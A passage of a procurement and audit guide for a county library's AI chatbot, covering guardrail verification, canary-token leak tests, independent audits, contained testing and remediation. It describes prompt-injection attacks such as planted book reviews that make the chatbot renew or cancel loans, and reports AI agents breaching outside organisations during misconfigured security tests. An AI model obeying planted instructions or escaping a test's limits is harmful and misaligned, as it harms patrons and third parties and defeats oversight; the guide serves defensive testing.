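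The library's own test covers only the library's attacks, so to check the vendor's figure, the library can ask for a supervised rerun. The vendor numbers its 10,000 scenarios and gives the library a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. The library then picks 300 numbers at random. Someone from the library watches as the vendor confirms the fingerprint and runs those 300 scenarios through the launch version. The observer needs to see only the results, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal any text.

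If the 99.2% figure is correct, the guardrail should miss two or three of the 300. Six or more misses would happen less than 4% of the time by chance, and the vendor would have to explain them. It might, for example, have measured the 99.2% on the guardrail alone, or on an older version.

The observer can also check how varied the scenarios are by reading 30 of them, chosen at random, in confidence. If the vendor made all 10,000 from 50 templates, the 30 would contain only about 23 different templates, and the repeats would be easy to spot. If all 30 look different, the vendor probably used many more than 50. A rerun can't show that the scenarios are difficult, since the vendor wrote them.

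If the vendor won't let the library watch the test, a third party such as a university or the state library agency can hold the scenarios and run the sample. It can also hold the library's private attacks, which is useful if the library has nobody to look after them. The library has to trust the third party's count, so it should ask how many attacks the third party ran, how many it left out and why.

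Libraries that use the same product can share the testing. If six libraries each write 50 attacks and the guardrail catches all 300, they have good evidence that it detects at least 99% of such attacks, which none of them could have shown alone. This works only if all six use the same version and settings and the attacks really differ. Each library must still test its own documents and loans system. Once one library has run a shared attack, the vendor has seen it, so the libraries should run their tests in the same week or reserve part of the set for each library.

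They will probably have to organise this themselves. OMB ordered a web repository where federal agencies can share what they learn about buying AI, but only the executive branch can use it.

Free, open-source tools such as Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT can send large numbers of attacks automatically, and county IT staff could probably set one up. A bad score is a serious warning, but a good score is weak evidence of security because vendors can download the same tools and tune their guardrails to the attacks. These tools often test a model directly, bypassing the web page and plugin. They may also use an automated judge, so somebody has to check its results for mistakes. The library should run the tools against a test copy of the chatbot, since thousands of messages could slow the public service and run up charges.

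### Planted markers and the Dragos study

A vendor may promise to delete conversations after 30 days, or to share them only with its model supplier. The buyer can sometimes check such promises by planting markers, but not by attacking the chat window. A marker, often called a canary token, is a unique piece of false data, such as a web address created for the test. If anyone opens the address, the buyer gets an alert.

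The largest published use of this method on AI services comes from the industrial security firm Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how two million marked prompts exposed breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and "ignored Zero Data Retention settings". Under a zero-retention setting, a provider is not supposed to store a customer's messages.

Moore sent the prompts from July to November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each contained a single-use web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that he sent each secret in only one request to one provider. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, so when someone used a secret, he could tell which route had leaked it.

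In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 of the cloud keys planted as bait, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of automated requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The keys travelled alongside real customers' messages, which the attackers almost certainly copied too. Under30CEO reports that all three providers learned of the thefts from Dragos. Some resellers could read and keep prompts without breaking in, using ordinary logging features.

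The zero-retention results matter most to a library that relies on that setting. UA.News reports that systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. Requests sent through American companies that resold the laboratory's models had the same result. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened one address 24 days after Moore had sent it.

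OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many AI providers, dropped three of them in response to the findings. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the company also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 connections until they pass a check, and adopted marker tests itself. OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems.

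The evidence is stronger for theft than for broken retention promises, because nobody uses a stolen cloud key by accident, while an automatic safety scanner might open a web address within seconds and store nothing. A scanner is a less likely explanation when the address is opened 24 days later. The study concentrated on routers, resellers and hosting companies and, as Techno-Science points out, doesn't show that all AI providers leak. The library's vendor may buy its model directly from a large developer, which Moore recommends. The library should ask whether the vendor uses a router and, if so, which companies can receive patrons' questions.

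A library can run a much smaller version. The security company Thinkst offers free markers that take minutes to set up, according to Under30CEO. The library might put one web address in a test conversation, another in an invented patron's record, and a third in a staff document that the chatbot should never read. Each address must appear in only one place, and the library should not use passwords or keys that open anything real. It should first ask which of the vendor's systems open links automatically, so that it can recognise harmless alerts.

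If someone opens a link from a test conversation two months after the test, the library has good reason to ask who kept the conversation. If nobody opens it, that is much weaker evidence that the conversation was deleted, because a supplier can store a message for years without opening the link in it. Even if somebody opened the links in 1% of conversations, 100 test conversations with a link in each would have only a 63% chance of detecting it.

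### Faults the test will miss

A test of this size finds common faults and misses most rare ones. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, 153 attempts have about a 14% chance of finding it. On a service with 40,000 conversations a month, a persistent user could find it before the buyer does.

Library staff will also think of fewer attacks than a professional would, and may give up sooner. They see only what appears on the screen, so the chatbot may pass every test even if its plugin accepts forged conversation histories, the plugin's code exposes a billing key, or a login can open every borrower's record. Finding such faults takes a specialist with access to the code, settings and logs.

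## Commissioning an independent audit

The library's acceptance test can show whether common attacks work through the public web page. Finding out whether the chatbot's login could open every borrower's record requires examining code, settings and logs that the vendor may not want a customer to see. An independent auditor can examine them in confidence and sign an opinion on the findings.

### When an audit is worth its price

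An auditor can trace a message through the whole chatbot system and check claims that outside tests can't settle, such as who reads the log. People who took no part in the testing, including the county's governing board and other libraries, can use the auditor's signed opinion.

As a rough rule, an audit is worth buying if:

> price < chance of a serious fault × chance that the auditor finds it and the vendor fixes it × cost of the harm

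If the library thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious fault and a 50% chance that an audit would lead to its repair, the audit should cost less than 5% of the harm the fault would cause. These inputs are guesses, and nobody can put an exact price on a patron's privacy, so the rule is most useful for comparing versions of the chatbot. It rarely justifies auditing version A, which reads only public pages, but often justifies auditing version C, which takes payments. If six libraries share an audit of the same product, each pays a sixth of the price and still avoids its own share of the harm.

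The library should run its acceptance test first, so that it doesn't pay a specialist to find faults its own staff could find in an afternoon.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses and pays | One audit can serve all its customers | The vendor can pick a lenient firm and a narrow scope |
| Library chooses, vendor pays | The library controls the scope | The auditor may want future work from the vendor |
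| Library chooses and pays | The auditor answers to the library | Staff who want to launch on time may hope for a good result |
| Several libraries choose and pay | Each pays less | Someone must organise it, and each library's own settings need a separate check |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss these conflicts for companies that build the most advanced AI models. They say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result. But they think a fixed fee isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is critical. They want research into ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the company they audit.

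Ideally, the library itself chooses the auditor, and an official from outside the library, such as the county auditor, manages the contract. If the vendor contributes to the cost, it should pay the county, which then pays the auditor the same fee regardless of the findings.

The library should ask candidates how much of their income comes from the vendor and its suppliers. According to Brundage and colleagues, in other fields a client becomes a threat to a firm's independence when it accounts for about 10 or 15% of the firm's annual fees. The library should also ask whether anyone on the team owns shares in the vendor, recently worked there or expects to.

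An audit the vendor bought earlier may still be useful. The library should ask for the auditor's contract as well as the report, and ask whether the vendor dropped another auditor. A vendor that hired three firms and shows only the most favourable report has concealed important evidence.

### Firms that also sell guardrails

Many firms that test chatbots also sell protection for them. F5's sales brochure *AI runtime security solutions* describes a red-teaming product whose findings customers can quickly turn into rules for F5's guardrails. 김 (2026) reports in *에임인텔리전스, 'AI 레드티밍·가드레일'로 안전한 AI 생태계 구축* that the South Korean company AIM Intelligence plans to combine red teaming and guardrails in one platform.

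Using one firm for both testing and guardrails makes sense for a vendor that wants to fix faults quickly, but it can bias an audit in either direction. A firm that hopes to sell the library a guardrail gains from finding many failures, while a firm that already supplies the vendor with one gains from finding few.

The guardrail's maker should therefore not audit the chatbot. A firm that sells a competing guardrail could run some of the attacks as a subcontractor, provided the report discloses the firm's interest. A lead auditor without that interest would also have to judge the results and sign the opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar solution for experts who recently left an AI company, because excluding them all would leave too few qualified people.

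### Checking competence

The auditors need to understand web security, know how to attack language models, and be able to read the permissions in a loans system. One person may have all these skills, but a small team is more likely to. If several firms share the work, one lead auditor should take responsibility for all of it.

A famous consulting firm may send a team that has never tested a chatbot. The library should ask for the names of the people who would do the work, and for a past report with the client's details removed. A good report describes failures that depend on how the parts of the system interact. A report that only lists hostile questions and the model's refusals suggests that the firm tested only the model. The library can also ask how the firm would test for instructions planted in a book review.

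Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large source of technical skill for auditing, though these researchers would need extra training. For a county, a nearby computer science department might be a good subcontractor under an experienced lead auditor.

### Scope, access and criteria

The audit should cover the whole chatbot system in the version patrons will use. The library can accept the hosting company's existing report on its data centres and spend the auditor's time on the plugin, document retrieval, the loans tool and the log.

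Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the overall risk. They had large AI developers in mind, but each has an equivalent in the library:

- The auditor examines the vendor's best-protected installation, while the library gets a version with more permissions.
- The vendor changes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit.
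- Each part is safe alone but not in combination, like the models that Kaya and colleagues tested behind a faulty plugin.
- The chat window is secure, but an attacker can enter through the website where the vendor's staff change the settings.

How much of this the auditor can detect depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public web page only | Attack as a patron would, watch the browser's traffic, and read any plugin code the browser downloads | What the loans login can open, and what the log records |
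| Documents and logs as well | Check whether the guardrail blocked an attack or only flagged it, and compare the vendor's promises with its records | Faults that leave no trace in either |
| Code and settings as well | Read the permissions, follow a message to the loans tool, and switch off the guardrail to see what it adds | The inner workings of the supplier's model, and any later change |

For version B, which reads borrowers' accounts, the outside tester needs at least the settings of the loans connection. For version C, the auditor should see the code and settings of every part the vendor controls. Neither audit needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, because the faults that matter most are in the parts around the model. The model supplier is also unlikely to share the weights.

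The auditor also needs criteria for judging the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors of advanced AI have no criteria that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. The library has a simpler problem and can use its own list of forbidden outcomes, the vendor's promises in the contract, and the claim of "99.2% detected".

The library and auditor should agree on the criteria, main tests and pass marks before testing starts. The auditor should then be free to choose the attacks and follow up anything unexpected. If the contract limits the auditor to the vendor's test method, the audit may repeat the vendor's mistakes.

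### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of an AI developer deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they assume the company might try to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting, differences between documents and practice, concealment |
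| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to systems, internal records, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access, power to examine anything | Most concealment, significant safety gaps, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, compromised monitoring or hardware |
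| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks built into the hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Evasion methods and technical weaknesses that nobody yet knows |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor runs private tests, does some red teaming, reads documents and interviews a few key staff. The researchers acknowledge that other fields might not even call this an audit, but it provides more evidence than the company's own assessment.

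At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, examines decision records, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor can then catch a company that published only its best results, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively hiding anything.

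AAL-3 removes much of that reliance on trust by letting auditors look anywhere and watch for changes over several years. AAL-4 borrows from how arms control treaties are verified and could help countries check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Neither level is practical yet, but the researchers thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

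They estimate a cost of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. They call these loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". The figures are for companies with many models and large computing centres, so the library shouldn't use them to budget for its chatbot.

The paper is a proposal, and early pilots exist only for AAL-1. Several of its dozens of authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could benefit if audits became common. This doesn't undermine the paper's descriptions of what each level would miss, which are unusually frank for a proposal to expand auditing.

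### What carries over to one chatbot

The library needs to know whether an audit can detect deception as well as mistakes. Someone who tests the public page for two weeks may find an honest vendor's faults but probably wouldn't notice if the vendor had switched on a stricter guardrail for the test.

An outside test of version B would resemble AAL-1, with extra access to the loans settings. An audit of version C should use methods from AAL-2. The auditor would rerun a sample of the vendor's 10,000 attack scenarios, interview the person who configured the loans tool, and compare the test copy with the public service. This would still be far smaller than an AAL-2 audit because it covers only one product, so the library shouldn't call it an AAL-2 audit.

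An AAL-2 report on the model's developer would give the library some confidence in the model, but it would not cover the vendor's plugin or loans connection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audits into their purchasing rules, with the strongest requirements for high-stakes fields such as health and defence, so a library could reasonably ask for less.

To find a realistic price, the library can get quotes from several auditors for the same scope. Each quote should list the number of working days for each part of the system. A low price may mean that the firm plans to run an automated tool for a day and spend the rest of the time writing the report.

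### Guidance from South Korea, Japan, OWASP and NIST

In July 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a guide to AI security red teaming. The ministry said AI threats were increasingly difficult to deal with using conventional security frameworks, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026).

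The guide covers four stages of red teaming: planning and choosing the team, preparing, testing, and reporting the results. 방 (2026), in *"AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"...과기정통부, 매뉴얼 발간*, reports that it includes a checklist, testing tools and job descriptions for team members. The job descriptions could be especially useful to a library that has never hired for these roles. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026) adds that the guide divides test targets into four layers.

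The ministry and agency based the guide on a draft international standard for AI red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, and consulted security staff at private companies, red-teaming firms and academics. They also published a manual of threats and countermeasures with scenarios for eight sectors, including public administration. Both are free. The red-teaming guide is for anyone who wants to run a red team, including companies that operate AI services, so a vendor could follow it using only its own staff. A vendor that says it followed the guide may therefore not have had an independent audit.

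Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) has a similar guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). According to the guide, the institute red-teamed a system for a 2025 revision and explained the procedure in detail. Like the library's chatbot, that system retrieves documents before it answers. An English companion document, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), gives sample documents for each of three stages of the work.

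OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, is more useful for choosing which attacks to test. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and "excessive agency", or giving a chatbot more power than it needs. The list is a good check on coverage, but a vendor that "tested for the OWASP Top 10" might have tried only one attack for each risk. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) has tests for the application, model, infrastructure and data.

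NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is broader still, covering governance, bias and false information as well as security. It suggests red teaming as one of many voluntary measures, and recommends analysing the results further before an organisation bases decisions on them. NIST's more general framework for managing AI risk calls for assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not develop the system. An internal expert would not meet this report's definition of an independent auditor.

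| Guidance | Best use for the library | What the library still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's guide | Planning the work and staffing the team | Who is independent enough to sign |
| AISI Japan's guide | Sample plans and reports | Attacks on its own loans tool |
| OWASP's lists and tests | Checking that the auditor covers the main technical risks | How many attempts are enough |
| NIST's profile and framework | Connecting test results to the decision to launch | Detailed tests and a pass mark |

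The library can ask for a test plan that follows the order of the Korean stages and covers at least OWASP's risks. If the plan leaves out any of these risks, the auditor should explain why.

### How governments regulate auditors

In many places, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. California has begun to change this with AB 1405, a 2026 law that sets up a state register of AI auditors. The 2025 version of the bill had auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct. A library can check the final text for when enrolment becomes compulsory and whether it applies to an audit that no law requires. Registration makes an auditor easier to identify and complain about, but doesn't prove that the auditor can find a faulty plugin.

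A buyer could learn more from California's new certification for organisations that review AI for safety risks than from registration, because somebody has to judge the applicant. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but they don't need to be good at attacking chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards, inspect audits and withdraw a firm's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm may avoid auditing risky systems if it fears that the company it criticises will sue.

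Until such a body exists, the library has to put these protections in its own contracts. The vendor can promise not to sue the auditor over honest findings or suspend the auditor's test accounts. The auditor can promise to disclose its interests and keep its working papers, so that another expert can check them if somebody disputes the result.

### Keeping the tests contained

In 2026 several security tests of AI models harmed organisations that had no part in them. 아시아투데이's *AI發 해킹 위협, AI로 막는다”…사이버 보안체계 고도화 나서는 정부* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked an outside platform and that Anthropic's Claude also broke into outside systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI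 case and found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) had joined the attack.

A library's audit is much less dangerous than those tests, which gave hacking tasks to powerful agents. But an auditor may also use AI agents to attack the chatbot, and the chatbot may have tools that send messages or change records. The network should block everything except the few addresses the test needs, because a model might not follow an instruction to stay inside the test area.

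The auditor should do most of the work on a separate copy of the chatbot, with invented patrons and a test version of the loans system. Before the first attack, the auditor can check that the copy is isolated by trying to send a request from it to a harmless outside address that the auditor owns. If the request arrives, someone should close the gap before the attacks begin. A short, gentle check of the public service can then confirm that it matches the copy.

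Everyone whose systems the test could affect must give written permission, including the library, the vendor, the cloud host and the suppliers of the model and the loans system. In South Korea, where the law forbids unauthorised intrusion into computer systems, the government plans to change the rules and pilot a scheme for ethical hackers, according to 세계일보's *AI 해킹 확산에 정부 대응 강화…화이트해커 제도화 추진*.

The permission should list the dates, accounts, addresses and types of attack. NIST's older guide to security testing, SP 800-115 (2008), has a template that buyers can adapt. It should also say when testing must stop:

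- The test reaches a system that is not on the list.
- A real patron's information appears.
- Text that the auditor planted turns up in an answer to a member of the public.
- The public service slows down, or the charges pass an agreed limit.
- Nobody can tell what an automated tool is doing.

Any tester, and one named person each at the library and the vendor, should be able to stop the test without asking anyone else. They need a way to stop it even at night, such as a switch that cuts off the test area's network. Testing should resume only after they have found the cause of the problem, saved the logs and told anyone whose data or systems the test affected. When testing ends, the auditor removes all planted documents, test accounts and temporary permissions.

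### The report the library should receive

The contract should specify what the audit report must contain. Otherwise, two weeks of expert work could produce only a few pages of screenshots and a green "low risk" label. Such a report would be little use to the library, because it would not give an official enough information to judge the risk or the vendor enough to fix the faults.

| Part of the report | What it should contain |
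|---|---|
| Version tested | Dates, model, plugin, instructions, filters, documents, tools and settings |
| People and interests | Names, roles, who paid, and any connection to the vendor or its suppliers |
| Methods and access | What the auditor tried, what the vendor showed, and which statements the auditor took on trust |
| Attempts | Number of different attacks and of repeats, by type and language |
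| Failures | Each successful attack, its severity and the harm it could cause |
| Untested areas | Everything the auditor left out or could not see, with the reason |
| Evidence | Enough detail for another expert to repeat each important result |
| Recommendations | A suggested repair for each fault |
| Signed opinion | Whether the system met the agreed criteria, with any reservations |
| Public summary | Scope, main results and limits, without instructions for attackers |

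AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添：最終報告書* (2025) is a sample report that a library could show to bidders. It includes a diagram of the system and the information that needs protection, a list of the attack scenarios with their results, and possible improvements. Brundage and colleagues' report format adds a statement of how much assurance the audit provides and the reasoning behind each conclusion. It also requires auditors to disclose what they excluded and why, for example because they lacked time or were refused access.

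The auditor should rate the severity of a failure by the harm, not by how often the attack worked. If one attack in 400 opened a stranger's borrowing record, the report should rank that above 50 successful attempts to make the chatbot write a poem. Because a model may answer differently each time, the auditor should repeat every successful attack, perhaps ten times, and report how many of the repeats worked.

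The evidence for each failure should include the exact messages, the time, the test account and the matching log entry. This evidence could help an attacker, so it belongs in a confidential appendix that only the vendor and a few county staff can read.

The vendor should see a draft and be able to correct factual errors. If it disagrees with a conclusion, the auditor can print its reply in the report, but the vendor shouldn't be able to rewrite the conclusion. The same applies to the library, whose director may be embarrassed by a bad result.

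If the vendor refuses to show something important, the auditor shouldn't assume that it is safe. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence either qualify their opinion or decline to give one. For the library, an opinion with such a limit might read:

> We tested the chatbot system described in Appendix 1 from 2 to 20 March. In our opinion it met the agreed criteria, except that the guardrail did not inspect text in Spanish-language documents. The Vendor did not let us examine its support staff's access to the log, so we give no opinion on that access. This opinion no longer applies if the Vendor makes a material change to the system.

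The public summary should keep both reservations. The auditor should confirm in writing that the summary is fair, because a vendor could otherwise publish "met the agreed criteria" and leave out the rest. The full report also gives the library its list of faults to fix and retest before launch.

### The danger of false comfort

Some critics would say an audit can leave a public body worse off. A library that knows its chatbot is untested may keep it away from patrons' accounts. After a favourable audit, the library might connect the chatbot to its loans and payment tools and stop looking for faults. Any fault the auditor missed could then do more harm than it could have before the audit.

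South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) made a related criticism in its February 2026 plan, *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*, which described the country's security checks as mostly one-off and static, with fundamental limits. Reported security breaches rose from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025. The rise doesn't show that the checks were useless, because nobody knows how many breaches would have happened without them. The committee proposed adding a system through which friendly hackers can report faults at any time.

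Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at a South Korean government institute, said that red teaming should continue throughout an AI system's life rather than be a single audit before launch, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤두식 보안TF 위원 "한국, 제로데이 방어 환경 아냐* (2026). Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit opinion to list the conditions it depends on and to stop being valid when any of them changes.

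An auditor can also miss faults that are already there, and the library can get a rough idea of how many. Before the audit, someone at the vendor plants a few harmless faults in the test copy without telling the auditor, a method that software testers call fault seeding. If the auditor is equally likely to find planted and real faults:

> estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found

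Suppose the auditor finds four of five planted faults and 12 real ones. The estimated total number of real faults is 12 × 5 ÷ 4, or 15, so about three remain unfound. This estimate is very uncertain because only five faults were planted. By the 95% Wilson interval, the auditor's true rate of finding such faults could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Still, if the auditor finds only one of the five, the library has good reason to doubt a clean report.

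An audit that ends in a badge carries a serious risk of false comfort. The risk is much smaller if the report lists what the auditor did not test and when the opinion expires, because readers can then see how much is still unknown. Without an audit, the library would rely on the vendor's 99.2% figure, which is also comforting and which nobody independent has checked.

The library can reduce the danger by deciding before the audit what a good result would allow. It might agree to switch on loan renewals if the auditor finds no way into another patron's account, but leave payments off regardless of the result. Staff would then have no reason to treat a favourable opinion on renewals as permission for anything else.

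## Getting faults fixed and deciding whether to launch

Suppose an auditor's report lists four faults in a county library's chatbot, which reads borrowers' accounts and renews loans. The library director has promised patrons a launch in May. Before then, the library has to work out how serious each fault is and check the vendor's repairs. A named official must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

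### Rating severity by harm

The library can grade faults on a four-level scale. A critical fault lets an outsider read many people's records or move money. A high-severity fault lets an outsider read or change one person's record. A medium-severity fault misleads patrons or exposes a conversation that is not linked to an account, and a low-severity fault wastes money or embarrasses the library.

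The grade depends on what the chatbot can reach, so the same fault can be minor in one version and serious in another.

| Fault | A: public pages | B: reads accounts | C: renews loans and takes payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin accepts a forged conversation history | Low: a stranger gets free computing | High: a stranger may read another patron's loans | Critical: a stranger may trigger a payment |
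| The chatbot obeys text planted in a document | Medium: patrons read a false closing notice | High: a patron's loans may leak | Critical: a patron may pay for something she never ordered |
| The last conversation stays open on a shared computer | Medium: the next user reads a private question | High: the next user also sees her loans | Critical: the next user may pay from her account |
| The chatbot reveals its system instructions | Low | Low | Low, unless they contain a password |

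Many security firms use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each fault a score from 0 to 10. The base score describes the fault in general. Auditors can adjust it for a particular installation, and the library should ask its auditor to do so.

A low success rate is rarely a good reason to lower a grade, because an attacker can keep trying.

### The remediation record

A remediation record lists each fault with its severity, owner, fix, deadline and retest result. The library received its audit report on 1 April, and its contract gives the vendor 14 days to repair faults that expose patrons' records or accounts.

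| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot's login can open every borrower's record | The plugin accepts forged chatbot replies | A planted book review can make the chatbot renew or cancel a reader's loans | A persistent user can get the chatbot to write essays and code |
| Severity | Critical | High | High | Low |
| Owner | Vendor's integration engineer | Vendor's plugin developer | Library's web manager | Vendor's guardrail engineer |
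| First step | Disconnect the loans system on 1 April | Same as fault 1 | Remove reviews from the chatbot's index on 1 April | None |
| Fix | A login that opens only the logged-in patron's record | Keep the history on the vendor's server | No reliable repair, so the reviews stay out | Stricter instructions and filter |
| Deadline | 15 April | 15 April | 2 April | 30 April |
| Retest | Loans system refused all 20 attempts to open another test patron's record | Failed on 14 April, passed on 22 April | None of 30 new planted reviews affected an answer | 3 of 60 new attacks worked |
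| Status | Closed | Closed a week late | Closed by removal | Open, accepted until 30 September |

The real record should give people's names instead of their job titles. It should also list anything the auditor could not examine, such as which of the vendor's support staff can read the log.

Nobody can fully repair fault 3, because the model may follow the instructions in any hostile review that a filter misses. Now that the library has removed the reviews from the chatbot, patrons can no longer ask it what other readers thought of a novel, but they can still read the reviews in the catalogue. The library could have kept the reviews and removed the renewal tool instead. A planted review could then still have misled patrons, but it couldn't have changed their loans.

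The British government's chatbot has a similar limit. Which? reports that it offers no translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

US federal agencies keep a comparable record called a plan of action and milestones. It lists each weakness, who is responsible for it, the resources needed and the dates for each step. OMB tells agencies to leave the original completion date unchanged and note delays separately, so a reader can see how long a repair has been delayed. The library should do the same with fault 2.

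An official can authorize a federal system while items on its plan are still open. This is sensible for small faults, but it means an authorized system may have a long list of unfinished repairs. A buyer who hears that a product has federal authorization should ask which items were still open when the official signed.

### Why blocking the reported example is not a fix

The first retest of fault 2 failed because the vendor had blocked only the forged sentence quoted in the auditor's report. The tester reworded the sentence and got past the block.

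The Government Digital Service (GDS) doesn't make ad-hoc fixes for particular questions in GOV.UK Chat because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*. GDS made this rule with accuracy in mind, but it applies even more to security, because attackers deliberately look for wording the developers didn't anticipate.

A retest should still begin with the original attack. If it worked with probability *p* before the repair, the number of clean reruns that an unrepaired chatbot would have only a 5% chance of producing is:

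> reruns needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To support a claim that it has been fixed, an attack that worked 40% of the time needs 6 reruns in which it fails every time, and one that worked 5% of the time needs 59. A vendor who tries the second attack ten times and declares it fixed has shown very little, because all ten attempts would fail about 60% of the time even with no repair.

The reruns cover only the original wording, so the tester should also try variants with the same aim. These should use different wording and languages, spread the attack over several messages, and, if the chatbot reads documents that outsiders can edit, hide the attack in one of them. If 60 varied attacks all fail, the true success rate for such attacks is probably below about 5%.

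The tester needed fewer attempts to check the repair of fault 1 because ordinary software now enforces the limit. The tester used the chatbot's login directly, without the model, and read the permission settings. A repair that depends on a filter or on the model's instructions can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Someone other than the person who made the repair should write and run the variants, because that person will naturally test the cases the repair was designed for. The auditor or another outsider should retest critical and high-severity faults. A librarian who had no part in the work can retest low-severity faults.

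The retest must also include harmless questions. If the vendor tried to repair fault 4 by blocking every message containing the word "essay", the chatbot would turn away a student who wanted James Baldwin's essays. If refusals in a set of 300 everyday questions rose from 3 to 12, and each of the library's 40,000 monthly conversations contained one everyday question, about 1,200 more questions a month would go unanswered. GDS similarly required each change to improve at least one of six measures, such as accuracy or safety, without making the others worse.

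A later improvement can bring back a fault that was already fixed. The Government Digital Service (GDS) is considering showing the beginning of an answer before the chatbot has finished it, which users liked in tests. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) notes that this would require redesigning some of the guardrails. A filter that checks the complete answer would run too late to block words the user has already read. The library should therefore keep its retests and repeat them after every material change.

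### Who may launch, and on what conditions

The library should write its launch conditions before it sees the retest results. No law requires the conditions below, so each library can adapt them.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| An outsider can still read a patron's record, act on an account or move money | No launch and no pilot |
| Only the vendor has checked the repair of a critical or high fault | No launch until someone else retests it |
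| The auditor could not examine something that handles patrons' records | No launch until the auditor examines it or the library removes it |
| The version for launch differs from the version tested | No launch until someone tests the changes |
| Nobody at the library can switch the chatbot off | No launch |
| Medium faults remain, and staff can contain the harm | Limited pilot |
| Only low faults remain, and an official accepts them in writing | Launch with an expiry date |

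A limited pilot might admit 500 invited patrons for three months, with staff reading a sample of conversations every week. This limits the harm from wrong answers, because fewer people see them, but it protects much less against an attacker. With fault 1 still open, a single invited patron could have read the records of everyone in the county.

The person who accepts the residual risk should have the authority to stop the launch and should not be the project's manager, who will be judged on launching on time. For this version, the library director signs after consulting the county's privacy officer. If the director has publicly promised a launch date, a county official would be a better choice.

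The statement should be specific enough that the signer could later turn out to be wrong:

> I accept one known fault in version 4.2 of the library's chatbot. A persistent user can sometimes make it write essays or code at the library's expense. In the retest, 3 of 60 attacks worked. We expect about two cases a month and could see five or six. These cases do not expose patrons' records. This approval ends on 30 September, or sooner if the vendor makes a material change.

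The estimate assumes 40 hostile conversations a month, each trying this attack once. The attack succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts, a rate of 5%, which would mean two cases a month. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 14%, which would mean five or six.

A warning above the chat window may not be enough to make a risk acceptable. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in the first trial of GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Patrons may trust their library in the same way.

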